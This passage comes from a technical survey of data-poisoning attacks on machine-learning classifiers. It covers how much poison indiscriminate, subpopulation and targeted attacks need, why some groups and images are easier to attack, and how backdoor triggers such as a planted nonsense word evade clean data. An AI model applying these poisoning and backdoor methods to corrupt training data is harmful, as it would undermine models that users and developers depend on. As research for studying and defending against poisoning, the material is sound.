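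| 50.5% | 16,400 | 61 | 5,000 |

The true dose is 8 times N/n for the first coin and 82 times N/n for the second, and the factor keeps growing as the coin gets closer to fair, so no single constant can make the conjecture true for every task with noisy labels. For these coins, the tolerable share falls in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n.

The attacker can almost always overturn the vote if the coin's probability of heads differs from 1/2 by less than the attacker's share of the data, as in the example with 10,000 tosses.

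The inverse rule works when the evidence lies in rare but decisive examples. Suppose the two tasks differ only in the label of one kind of input, which makes up 1% of the data and has no label noise. A learner can then tell the tasks apart with 90% reliability from about 160 clean examples, and an attacker has to change 1% of the data, or 10,000 examples in a set of a million. The rule's estimate, N/n, is close to that, at about 6,200.

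The Gaussian case has the same problem as the coins when a test input is almost equally far from two centres. For the second input in the Gaussian table, k/Δ is about 25, but detecting a shift of 0.2 in a class centre with 90% reliability takes about 160 examples from that class alone. The proof therefore shows that the attacker needs at most order Δ/k of the data, but it doesn't establish the inverse relation with n for near ties.

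### Does the conjecture overstate indiscriminate attacks?

Suya and colleagues argue that the conjecture can be too pessimistic about indiscriminate attacks that only insert points, because it covers attackers who can also remove examples and concerns one known test example at a time. They also point out that n is usually unknown.

An attacker who targets one test example needs to tamper with far less data than one who wants to raise the overall error substantially. In the memorisation task, deleting 0.1% of the data ruins one of the 1,000 inputs, which adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall error. To ruin 100 inputs, the attacker would have to delete 10% of the data.

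Kearns and Li had already found that learners can tolerate more poison when the attack is untargeted. They showed how to adapt an algorithm that needs s clean examples so that it tolerates a noise rate of order (ln s)/s, provided this rate is also well below the target error. The adapted learner runs the algorithm many times on small samples and keeps the model that disagrees with the fewest additional examples. For s = 1,000, (ln s)/s is 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for 1/s. At a noise rate of 0.7%, about one run in 1,000 uses no poisoned examples.

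Whether the attacker can also remove points matters less. An attacker who can only insert points can add the examples that the other task would have produced more often, as with the newsletters and receipts. Adding about δN such points gives both tasks the same training distribution, so the learner can only guess between them. Forbidding removals therefore changes the number of poisoned samples needed by at most a small constant factor in such cases.

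The conjecture also does not account for the constraint set. Limits on pixel values or word counts would not exclude the poison in these attacks, which consists of ordinary inputs with misleading labels. A restriction on labels could exclude it, for example if everything an attacker sends to a spam filter enters the training set labeled as spam.

A particular learner can also be more vulnerable than the conjecture would predict. Widening the pixel range on MNIST 1–7 raised the damage to the SVM more than sixfold. The sample complexity n did not change, so it cannot explain the increase, but Sep/Size can. This is because n describes the best possible learner, while Sep/Size describes one that an attacker can influence with distant points.

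Measuring n is also hard, because any known learner gives only an upper limit on it. Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers on small parts of two datasets and then changed only the training recipe, mainly the automatic distortions applied to the images. On CIFAR-10, the new models matched the old ones' accuracy with half as much data, and on a set of German traffic signs they needed a quarter to a third as much. An estimate of n based on the original models would have been too high by the same factors, and the lethal dose calculated from it would have been too low.

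## Why are some groups and single examples easier to poison than others?

On the Adult census data, 3% poison adds only 3.2 points to a linear SVM's overall error, but the effect of poisoning differs greatly between groups of people. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained a small neural network on Adult and attacked one group at a time. The attacker took members of the group from a separate sample, gave them the wrong label and added them to the training set. The researchers then measured how much accuracy fell on new members of the group.

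A clustering algorithm divided the people into 100 groups. With two poisoned examples for each clean member of the targeted group, accuracy fell by 66.7 percentage points in the worst-hit group and by an average of 36.7 points in the worst five. The next five lost an average of only about 8 points, which brought the average for the worst ten down to 22.4. With one poisoned example per clean member, the attacks on the worst five groups lowered accuracy on everyone else by an average of just 1.4 points.

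The exact figures for single groups are unreliable, because the groups had only about 48 members on average. The worst-hit group lost 33.3, 37.5 and 66.7 points at three levels of poison. These are simple fractions (one third, three eighths and two thirds), which suggests that the test set contained very few of the group's members. Picking the worst of 100 groups also makes it more likely that chance inflated the loss.

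Poisoning also reduced accuracy by different amounts for groups defined by personal attributes. Accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On a set of face photographs labelled by gender, accuracy fell 40 points, from 100% to 60%, for Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age band, but 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45.

### Why position matters

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* used a stronger attack and measured how much poison it takes to make a linear SVM misclassify half of a group. The researchers chose half because a few outliers often determined the result when the attack had to affect every member. Their 1,430 two-dimensional datasets varied in class separation and label noise. They split each dataset into 16 clusters and attacked the class −1 members of each cluster.

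In 44% of these groups, the clean model already misclassified at least half of the members, so no attack was needed, and the comparison covers the other 12,317 groups. When the clean model's accuracy was 70% or lower, most groups were easy to attack. In one such dataset, attacking even the hardest group shown took only 70 poisoned points for 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. When the clean model was more accurate, the difficulty varied much more. In one well-separated dataset, the required proportion ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%.

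How easily a group can be poisoned depends largely on where it lies within its class. The interactive article *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* compares a group at the edge of its class, which was easy to attack, with one in the middle, which took more than 800 poisoned points.

A linear classifier has a straight boundary, which makes groups at the edge of a class easier to poison than groups near its centre. Suppose a class forms a round Gaussian cloud. Any line that puts the centre of the cloud on the wrong side also puts at least half of the class there, but a line can reach a point two standard deviations from the centre by cutting off only 2.3% of the class. The attacker can therefore tilt the boundary to misclassify a group at the edge while leaving most other predictions unchanged.

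Some groups at the edge of a class are harder to poison than others. If the centre of the class lies directly between a group and the other class, any straight boundary that gives the group the other class's label must also misclassify the centre or part of the other class.

### Predicting difficulty from the loss difference

We cannot see where a group lies in a space with many dimensions, so the researchers used a number, the loss difference, to capture its position. For each group, they generated target models that misclassify at least half of its members and chose the one with the lowest loss on the clean training data. They then subtracted the clean model's loss on the same data. The difference is small if the attacker can change the predictions for the group without making many other predictions wrong.

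As with the flip in the Gaussian model, training selects the target model only if the poison makes up for its higher loss on the clean data. If we leave the weight penalty aside, this gives

number of poisoned points ≥ (L(target) − L(clean))/D,

where L is the total loss on the clean training data and D is the most that one allowed point can contribute. More precisely, D is the largest amount by which an allowed point's loss under the clean model can exceed its loss under the target model. If the loss difference is 300 and D is 3, the attacker needs at least 100 points. For a group that costs only 30 in clean loss, the minimum falls to ten.

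In the experiments, the loss difference correlated strongly with the amount of poison needed, but the group's size and the clean model's accuracy and loss on the group did not. For example, two groups in the same dataset had similar sizes and were about equally far from the boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, yet one needed only half as much poison as the other. Distance to the boundary does not measure how many other points the boundary would have to cross to reach the group.

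Part of the correlation may come from the way the researchers searched for attacks. For one group, the attack needed 87 poisoned points with a good target model and 647 with a poor one. The predictor and the attack drew on the same pool of target models, so if the search found only poor targets for a group, both its loss difference and its measured difficulty would be too high. The paper shows the correlations only as plots, without coefficients, so we cannot say how much of the variation the loss difference explains.

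### Does the predictor work on Adult?

The researchers repeated the test with a linear SVM on 15,682 people from Adult. They formed 4,338 groups of people with low incomes, each defined by a combination of up to three attributes, such as occupation, sex and education. The clean model already misclassified at least half the members in 1,602 of these groups. Among the other 2,736, the loss difference again correlated strongly with difficulty, while the other three measures did not.

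The number of poisoned points needed also varied widely here. The attack needed 1,490 for people who had never married but only 281 for divorced craft and repair workers, even though the clean model classified the low-income members of both groups perfectly.

We can't tell from the loss difference what kind of people are at risk, so the researchers also calculated what share of all the people with a group's attributes had high incomes. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, those with a higher share were generally easier to attack. If the model predicts a low income for everyone with these attributes, it is already wrong about the high earners. Reversing its prediction corrects those mistakes, which offsets part of the loss on the low earners.

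This pattern has many exceptions. Even among groups in which 20% to 30% of people had high incomes, some were much harder to poison than others. Attacking female clerical workers whom the census listed as "not in family" took poison equal to 7% of the training set, but attacking those listed as "unmarried" took only 2%. The two groups were similar in size, at 1.3% and 1.1% of the training data, and the clean model classified both perfectly.

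### Are small groups easier to attack?

For some learners, a group's size alone determines how many poisoned points an attack needs. If a learner predicts the most common label in each group, an attacker can reverse a group's prediction by adding slightly more mislabelled points than the group has clean members, so the smallest group takes the fewest points to attack. Jagielski and colleagues proved a version of this for learners that decide group by group. A linear SVM uses one boundary for all groups, so neighbouring points also affect the result.

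Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) found in *Fragile Giants* that small groups were the hardest to damage in neural networks. They trained language models to recognise toxic online comments and flipped the labels of two thirds of the comments in a chosen group. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points in the smallest groups, but by an average of 48 points in a group of 314 comments and 79 points in a group of 5,541.

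This does not contradict the results for linear SVMs, because those experiments measured the poison each group needed as a share of the whole training set. Here, flipping two thirds of each group's labels means changing about 18 times as many comments in the group of 5,541 as in the group of 314. With the same number of poisoned comments in each group, the order might have been different.

The damage also depended on the model. On the 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists, accuracy fell by 2 points in the smallest language model and by 82 points in a larger one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn a separate rule for such a group, while smaller ones treat its members much like other comments. If so, a group that we can easily name is vulnerable only when the model can distinguish it from other examples.

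### From groups to single images

Some individual test images are also harder than others for an attacker to get misclassified. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, attacked 100 test images of planes from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They used gradient matching, which makes tiny changes to training images so that training on them shifts the model's weights toward misclassifying the target. The 500 poisoned images, 1% of the training set, kept their correct labels and looked normal to a person.

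For each plane image, Xu and colleagues tried to make the network predict each of the nine other classes, repeating every attack from eight random starting points. The average success rate was 78.94%, but results varied widely between targets. Attacks succeeded every time for 58.67% of the 900 combinations of image and wrong class, and in fewer than 40% of attempts for another 17.44%.

To predict which images are vulnerable, Xu and colleagues used ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), which measures how consistently clean training runs classify an image correctly. They trained 100 networks on clean data from different random starting points and recorded each network's prediction after each of 40 epochs, or passes through the training data. EPA is the share of these 4,000 predictions that are correct:

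EPA = (1/MN) · Σₘ Σₙ 1{fₘ,ₙ(x) = y}.

Here M is the number of training runs, N is the number of epochs, and fₘ,ₙ(x) is the prediction of run m after epoch n. The term in braces is 1 if the prediction matches the true label y and 0 otherwise. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on one picture of a car with an EPA of 0.9988, and 90% of the time on another with an EPA of 0.6775.

Xu and colleagues then compared the 50 images with the highest EPA in each class with the 50 lowest. For planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA ones. Some low-EPA images need no attack because the clean model already predicts the attacker's target class. This cannot explain the gap, because the clean model predicts at most one of the nine wrong classes for an image in any run. Even if it predicted a wrong class for every low-EPA image in every run, attacks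 targeting the other eight classes would still succeed about 93% of the time.

An image's training history predicts how easy it is to attack much better than the finished model's confidence does. Xu and colleagues studied attacks meant to make a model classify planes as birds, comparing images with an average EPA of 0.996 with others that averaged 0.925. The clean model's average confidence in the correct label was at least 99.8% for both groups, and slightly higher for the second. Yet the attacks succeeded 46.8% of the time on the first group and 90.5% on the second. If networks learn an image late or forget it during training, the final prediction may be confident but still easy to change.

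The gap between easy and hard images also depends on the amount of poison. The table gives success rates for pictures of dogs, which are among the easiest targets.

| Poisoned share of the training set | High-EPA dogs | Low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

At 1% poison, the attack is so strong that EPA makes almost no difference. In another test, with ten images in each group, attacks on low-EPA images succeeded 70.0% of the time with 0.1% poison. Attacks on high-EPA images needed far more poison to do about as well, succeeding 72.5% of the time with 5% poison.

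### Which wrong label is easiest to produce?

EPA gives each image a single score, but an attacker may find it easy to turn a ship into a plane and hard to turn it into a frog. Xu and colleagues therefore defined a poisoning distance for each pair of image and wrong label. They start with the clean model's weights w and calculate the gradient g of the loss that the image would have with the wrong label yₚ. The distance is the smallest step against this gradient that produces the wrong prediction:

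δ = min{η > 0 : f(x; w − ηg) = yₚ}.

A binary search finds this value without poisoning. Xu and colleagues also calculate τ, Lu and colleagues' minimum poisoning ratio, for the weights after this step. Other weights can produce the same wrong prediction, so an image with a high τ is not necessarily safe.

Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest wrong class for each of the ten true classes, and δ and τ each ranked the two correctly in eight cases. For ships, the easiest wrong class had a success rate of 93% and an average distance of 0.085, while the hardest had a success rate of 67% and an average distance of 0.119. For horses, the distances were in the wrong order, at 0.137 for the easiest wrong class and 0.106 for the hardest. Values for single images vary so much that these averages are only a rough guide to any one attack.

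### Where the scores fail

The comparison of high-EPA and low-EPA images uses only the top and bottom 5% of each class, so it makes EPA look more useful than it is for ordinary targets. On 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was −0.144, so EPA explained about 2% of the variation. This may be partly because most attacks succeeded every time, which left little variation to explain. For bullseye polytope, an attack that surrounds the target with poisoned images in the network's feature space, the correlation was −0.511, so EPA explained about 26% of the variation.

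EPA was a poor guide to which images were easiest to poison on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Low-EPA images should have been the easiest targets, but with 0.05% poison, gradient matching towards one wrong class succeeded on only 25.0% of attempts for them, compared with 84.4% for images in the middle and 65.6% for high-EPA images.

Xu and colleagues blame underfitting, because each class has only 500 training images and the predictions fluctuate during training. They also used only eight clean runs to calculate EPA instead of 100. The number of classes could be another cause. The attack counts as successful only if the network predicts one particular wrong class, and when the network has low confidence on an image, its prediction may vary among dozens of others.

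### The fewest label changes that flip a prediction

Success rates measure a particular attack, and a better attack might change which targets rank as easiest to poison. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* defines a target's difficulty independently of any particular attack. It defines robustness as the smallest number of training labels that an attacker must change before some linear classifier can fit every label and give the test example the desired prediction.

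The proof that this problem is NP-complete starts from vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of finding a small set of points in a network that together touch every link. For a triangle, two corners are enough, since every side touches at least one of them.

We turn the triangle into a training set with four features. Each corner becomes an example labelled −1, with a 1 in its own feature and zeros elsewhere. Each side becomes an example labelled +1, with a 1 in the features of both its corners and in the fourth feature. The test example has a 1 only in the fourth feature, and the attacker wants the model to label it −1.

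For a classifier without a bias, the fourth weight must then be negative. A side can keep its label +1 only if at least one of its corners has a positive weight, and the attacker must change a corner's label to make its weight positive. So every side needs at least one changed corner. Changing a side's label instead doesn't reduce the number of changes, because changing one of its corners would work just as well. Finding the fewest label changes is therefore as hard as finding the smallest vertex cover.

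The published proof leaves out the bias, although the paper's definition of a linear classifier includes one. The rule x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5 fits all six original labels and already predicts −1 for the test example, so the attacker would not have to change anything. The theorem still holds, because we can repair the construction by adding four copies of an all-zero example labelled +1. The bias then cannot be negative unless the attacker changes all four labels, which is more changes than altering two corners requires.

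An exact answer is impractical to compute for large datasets, so the researchers computed an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, they added many copies of the test example with the desired label, trained a classifier and counted the original training labels it got wrong. Changing those labels is always enough. For the lower limit, they split the training set into small parts, solved each part exactly and added up the results. The table shows averages for five of their 15 datasets, along with how often retraining on the changed labels produced the desired prediction.

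| Task | Training examples | Upper limit on label changes | Lower limit | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten zeros and fours | 1,404 | 11 (0.8%) | 0.03 | 17% |
| Income, from census records | 80,136 | 2,542 (3.2%) | 87 | 33% |
| Pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 1,390 (12.9%) | 0.01 | 98% |
| Film review sentences, as word features | 6,920 | 1,758 (25.4%) | 0.96 | 99% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 3,548 (31.7%) | 111 | 93% |

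For one handwritten zero, changing two labels was enough for some linear classifier to classify it as a four. The low success rate on this task shows that ordinary training often doesn't find such a classifier. A small number of required label changes is therefore a warning that an example may be vulnerable, but an attacker may not be able to change the prediction with so few changes in practice.

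A test example with a large count isn't necessarily safe either. If no linear classifier fits the original labels, the count includes every label that the new classifier gets wrong, even those unrelated to the test example. On the film reviews, an older method called IP-Relabel, which uses knowledge of the victim's model, changed only 67 labels on average, compared with an upper limit of 1,758. Retraining on its changes produced the desired prediction 61% of the time.

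The lower limits are usually too low to rule out an attack that changes only a few labels. On the census records, the limit was zero for at least half of the test examples, though it exceeded 500 label changes for 5% of them. Even for those examples, the limit is guaranteed only for a classifier that fits every changed label. An SVM may misclassify some training examples, so an attacker might be able to flip its prediction with fewer changes.

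## Do the same properties explain attacks on neural networks?

A linear classifier works on fixed inputs, so poison can only change how it weighs them. A neural network also learns features from the training data, and poison can change those too. Suya and colleagues tested their measures on neural networks. The measures correctly ranked two image datasets by vulnerability to poisoning when the networks were small and similar, but not when one network was much deeper.

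### Measuring separation inside a network

The last layer of most image classifiers is a linear classifier. The layers before it form the feature extractor, which turns an image into features, the numbers that the last layer takes as input. Suya and colleagues trained a network on clean data, passed clean images through its feature extractor, and calculated Sep/SD and Sep/Size on the features as if they were the inputs to an ordinary linear model.

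With ten classes, they compared each class with every other class separately and kept the lowest ratios, as they had for linear models on all ten digits. They first tried comparing each class with the other nine combined, but that made CIFAR-10 look about as separable as MNIST, although their networks classified only about 70% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and more than 99% of MNIST digits. They chose the pairwise comparison partly because it ranked the datasets in the order they expected.

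Sep/Size is harder to calculate because the constraint set applies to pixels, while the measure needs the set of features those pixels can produce. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the extractor computes two features, max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). At least one feature is always zero, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible but the point halfway between them is not. If the last layer gives both features a weight of 1, the true scores run from 0 to 1. Treating each feature's range separately would give scores from 0 to 2 and double Size.

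A real network repeats this kind of step over many layers. Some methods calculate an outer limit on the features layer by layer, but Suya and colleagues did not have time to apply one. Instead, they let each feature vary between its lowest and highest values on clean images. This range can also make Size too small, since a poisoned image with valid pixels may produce feature values outside it.

Another problem is that the victim trains the feature extractor on the poisoned data, while the measures are calculated with an extractor trained on clean data. The two extractors give clean images different features, so the clean extractor only approximates the victim's. Suya and colleagues expect the measures to work better when the victim keeps a pretrained extractor fixed and trains only the last layer.

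### Stronger attacks on networks

The attacks used on linear classifiers mostly fail on networks. Many of them rely on target models trained on flipped labels, but flipped labels do little harm to networks. In 2022, Lu and colleagues added one mislabelled digit for every clean one, and the accuracy of two MNIST networks fell by only 0.1 and 0.07 points.

Their own attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), uses a second network to produce the poison. This network takes clean images and their labels and alters only the images. The attack alternates between one update of the attacker's network and 20 updates of the victim's. Each attacker update takes into account how the victim's weights will respond to the changed images. At the end, the victim trains from scratch on the clean and poisoned data.

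At a poisoning ratio of 3%, TGDA lowered accuracy on MNIST by 2.8 percentage points for logistic regression, 1.5 for a three-layer network and 1.1 for a small convolutional network. TGDA took 75 hours to attack the convolutional network, while an older method for networks took 2,153 hours and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points.

These small losses do not rule out much larger ones. In 2023, Lu and colleagues changed the convolutional network's weights directly, without any poison. A change half as large as the weights lowered accuracy by 24.8 points. TGDA had moved the weights further, by 74% of their size, but in a much less harmful direction.

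They then used the directly altered weights as the target for a new attack, gradient cancelling. This refinement of the KKT attack starts from copies of clean images and adjusts their pixels until their pull on the weights cancels that of the clean data. With 3% poison, accuracy on the same network fell by 9.6 points when pixel values could go outside the normal range, and by 5.9 points when they were restricted to the range of the clean images.

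### How much poison does a target network need?

For linear classifiers, the threshold τ is the poisoning ratio below which no poison can produce a given target model. Lu and colleagues extended the threshold to neural networks with any number of classes.

The gradients from the clean and poisoned data must cancel for every weight. The threshold comes from checking one combination of weight changes, in which all the last layer's weights grow slightly in proportion. This makes the network more confident in every prediction. For a harmful target, it usually raises the clean loss, because the network becomes more confident in its mistakes. The loss on the poison must then fall at the same rate.

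One poisoned image can compensate only so much. If the target gets the image wrong, more confidence raises its loss. If the target already gets it right with near certainty, more confidence barely lowers its loss. The greatest possible contribution is the number κ that solves

κe^κ = (c − 1)/e,

where c is the number of classes and e is about 2.718. This gives 0.28 for two classes and 1.10 for ten. The formula for linear classifiers then applies with κ in place of 0.28:

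τ = max(W·G/κ, 0),

where W·G is the rate at which the clean loss rises as the last layer's weights grow in proportion. If W·G is 0.55 and there are ten classes, the attacker needs at least 50 poisoned images for every hundred clean ones.

An attack on a neural network can fail even with enough poison to pass the threshold. The pulls on the earlier layers must also cancel, and training may still settle on a different set of weights where all the pulls cancel.

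Lu and colleagues calculate the thresholds for their image classifiers with the two-class value of κ, because it predicted the attack's success better than the ten-class value. For their main targets, the thresholds are 0.98 for the convolutional network on MNIST and 1.29 for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. The proven minimums for ten classes are about a quarter as large, roughly 0.25 and 0.33. For logistic regression on all ten digits, the same correction to the earlier figure of 1.15 gives a proven minimum of about 0.29.

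As with logistic regression, 3% poison is too little to reproduce any of these targets exactly but can still cause much of the accuracy loss. On ResNet-18, the target would have lowered accuracy by 21.7 points, and 3% poison aimed at it lowered accuracy by 13.7. Halving the target's weights made the attack stronger, as the linear theory would suggest. On the convolutional network, halving the weights reduced the reported threshold from 0.98 to 0.42 and increased the accuracy lost with 3% poison from 9.6 to 12.0 points.

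The threshold also applies to a particular target, not to a dataset as a whole. In these experiments, CIFAR-10 had a higher threshold than MNIST but lost more accuracy, because the two attacks had different targets and could do harm without reaching them.

### One correct ranking and one wrong one

Suya and colleagues compared their measures with the published results of both attacks. The table adds the TGDA result for ResNet-18 from Lu and colleagues' 2022 paper. Error increases are in percentage points at a poisoning ratio of 3%.

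| Dataset and network | Base error | Sep/SD | Sep/Size | Error increase, TGDA | Error increase, gradient cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.8% | 4.58 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 31.0% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 4.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 6.36 | 0.24 | 5.5 | 13.7 |

For the two small networks, which have similar architectures, the measures correctly predict which one suffers more damage. CIFAR-10 has much lower ratios and suffers about four times as much damage. This is weak evidence, since a random guess would be right half the time.

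The properties predict the wrong order when ResNet-18 replaces the small network on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18's features separate the classes better than the MNIST network's do, and its Sep/Size is higher, but gradient cancelling adds 13.7 points of error on CIFAR-10 and only 9.6 on MNIST. The lack of pixel limits probably doesn't explain this, because the order would change only if limits cut the CIFAR-10 figure to below the 5.9 points measured on MNIST with limits. TGDA also does more damage to ResNet-18 than to the MNIST network.

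The two CIFAR-10 rows are even harder to explain. Moving from the small network to ResNet-18 raises both ratios more than twentyfold, yet the damage from TGDA rises slightly, from 4.3 to 5.5 points. If the ratios had the same meaning in both networks, we would expect the damage to fall sharply.

One possible cause is that poison changes ResNet-18's features, so the separation measured on the clean model disappears during training. Another is that the estimate of Size is rough. No experiment has tested either explanation, for example by measuring Sep/SD again after the attack.

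The attacks may also be too weak to show how vulnerable each network is. The known damage to the MNIST network rose almost ninefold between the two papers, while the measures stayed the same. TGDA was not optimal even for logistic regression, since poison designed for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.2 points, while poison designed for logistic regression lowered it by only 2.8. Suya and colleagues say the counterexample calls for a systematic study if current attacks do nearly as much damage as possible, but nobody knows whether they do.

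### Architecture, training and dataset size

Changing the victim's network or training procedure can alter an attack's success as much as changing the task. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated four attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. The attacks were all targeted or backdoor attacks, so the results do not show how much poisoning would raise overall error.

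Feature collision gives poisoned images nearly the same features as the target image. Convex polytope surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images. The clean-label backdoor distorts correctly labelled images and adds a visible trigger. The hidden-trigger backdoor gives poisoned images features similar to those of images with the trigger, but the trigger isn't visible in them. The table gives attack success rates. The standard training column shows the rates when training also includes common practices: rescaling the inputs, randomly flipping and cropping images, and using stochastic gradient descent to adjust the weights.

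| Attack | Original set-up | ResNet-18 as victim | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 4% | 51% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 88% (unchanged set-up) | 12% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 80% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 18% | 11% |

Changing only the architecture nearly eliminated feature collision but had little effect on the clean-label backdoor. Standard training cut feature collision's success roughly in half and almost completely stopped the backdoor. The dataset was the same throughout, so neither pixel limits nor differences between its classes can explain these changes.

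Using the same poisoning ratio does not make experiments with different training set sizes comparable either. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and increased the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%. In 2022, Lu and colleagues found that two older indiscriminate attacks with a fixed ratio of 3% did less damage on larger samples of ones and sevens. But dataset size is unlikely to explain the wrong ranking of MNIST and CIFAR-10, because those attacks used training sets of similar size (42,000 and 35,000 images).

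Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark with fixed rules for every attack. They required poisoned images to stay close to the originals, chose targets at random, and repeated most tests 100 times. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker used a ResNet-18 to design 500 poisoned images. Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of attempts on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11, two other convolutional networks. Some of that drop occurs because the attacker designed the poison for ResNet-18, not because the other two networks are more robust.

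Xu and colleagues got a much higher success rate, 78.94%, with the same attack, architecture and share of poison, but they attacked only planes in that test and trained for 40 epochs instead of 200.

Attack success in the benchmark does differ greatly between datasets. Bullseye polytope succeeded in 3% of attempts on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but in 44% on a VGG16 trained on TinyImageNet, even though the poisoned share of the data was only a quarter as large. The attacker knew the architecture in both cases. TinyImageNet is a much harder task, and a VGG16 trained on clean data misclassifies about 41% of its test images, so the result is consistent with poorly separated classes being easier to attack. However, the change of network could equally explain the difference, and the TinyImageNet figure is based on only 25 trials.

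### Attacks that change the whole training set

Some poisoning methods can ruin a network on almost any image task, but only if they change nearly all the training data. People who publish images can use these methods to stop others from training useful models on those images. One method, error-minimising noise, adds small changes that make each image easier to fit. The network learns to recognise the added pattern instead of the object, and this shortcut is useless on ordinary test images.

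Lu and colleagues (2022) applied this method and a simplified version of TGDA to different shares of the CIFAR-10 training set. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images.

| Share of training images changed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 95.0% | 94.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% | 86.9% | 19.9% |
| Simplified TGDA | 95.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 16.7% |

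Most of the damage appears only when no clean images remain. If some do, the network cannot fit them with the shortcut, so it still has to learn features that ordinary images share. An attacker who can only add data cannot remove the clean images, and even adding one poisoned image for every clean one leaves half of the training set clean. When Lu and colleagues added images with error-minimising noise at a ratio of 3%, ResNet-18's accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

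These attacks also reverse what a high Sep/SD usually means. The added patterns make the classes easier to tell apart in the training set, so a high value there could be a result of the attack. Sep/SD describes the task itself only when it is measured on images the attacker has not changed.

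## Does more clean data protect a model against backdoors?

An indiscriminate attack has to outweigh the clean data, which train the model to predict correctly. Clean data do much less to counter a backdoor, because clean examples rarely contain the trigger and so hardly affect what the model learns about it.

An attacker could plant a backdoor in the earlier spam filter, which gives "prize" a weight of 1 and "meeting" a weight of −1, by using a nonsense word that no genuine email contains. The attacker gets spam with this word into the training set under the label "legitimate". A filter that gives the word a weight of −10 fits these messages and treats all genuine email exactly as before. Adding another million genuine emails would not change this, because the word's weight does not affect their scores.

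Counting a learner's mistakes instead of measuring its loss does not make it safer against backdoors. The guarantee covers only the error on clean data, where the filter with the planted word makes no extra mistakes.

### Memorisation capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out which learning tasks allow such an attack. They assume that some classifier available to the learner is perfect on clean data, and that the learner picks a classifier with no errors on the training set. The attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger that does not change their true label, and labels them as the other class.

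The memorisation capacity of a task is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs that the learner can label freely without harming its predictions on clean data. For every way of assigning one of the two labels to each set, some available classifier must give the sets those labels and still agree with the true rule on clean data with probability 1. The capacity never exceeds the VC dimension V.

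For backdoors, each set consists of all the inputs of one class with a permitted trigger added. Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity for such sets is at least 1, and that none can meet their definition of success if it is 0. When an attack exists, the number of poisoned examples that is enough is of order

(V + ln(1/δ))/e,

where e is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. For a linear filter with three word features and a bias, V is 4, so with e and δ both at 5% the expression gives 140, up to a constant factor.

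The formula for the number of poisoned examples an attack needs does not include the number of clean examples. The poisoned examples act as an ordinary training set for a second rule, and the learner needs as many of them as it would need to learn any rule of that complexity. As the clean data grow, the poisoned share can therefore shrink towards zero while the attack keeps working. For some models, one poisoned example can be enough, and *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) concerns attacks of this kind.

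The spam filter with the nonsense word has a memorisation capacity of at least 1, because changing the word's weight from 0 to −10 makes the filter label spam containing the word as legitimate instead of spam, without changing how it labels any genuine mail. If clean data occupy only s of d dimensions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s. When d is large enough compared with s, even a trigger in a random direction works, so the attacker does not need to know what the clean data look like.

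Now suppose clean inputs fill a disc evenly, the true boundary is the vertical line through its centre, and the learner considers only straight lines through the centre. Tilting the line by 9 degrees changes the predictions in two wedges, which together hold 5% of the clean data. Any line that changes a prediction inside the disc misclassifies clean points, so the memorisation capacity is 0.

More clean data does protect the learner in this second task. With 10,000 clean points, about 500 lie in the two wedges, and with a million, about 50,000 do. If the learner picks the line with the fewest mistakes, an attacker needs at least that many poisoned points to make it choose the tilted line, so the attack's success depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned.

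A more flexible learner can have spare capacity even when clean data fill the whole space. Suppose the true rule on the line from 0 to 1 changes its label once, but the learner allows five changes. The four spare changes allow two exceptions at single points, since each exception needs one change to begin and another to end. Large neural networks are far more flexible than this, which suggests that most of them have room for a backdoor.

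### What if clean data contain a little of the trigger?

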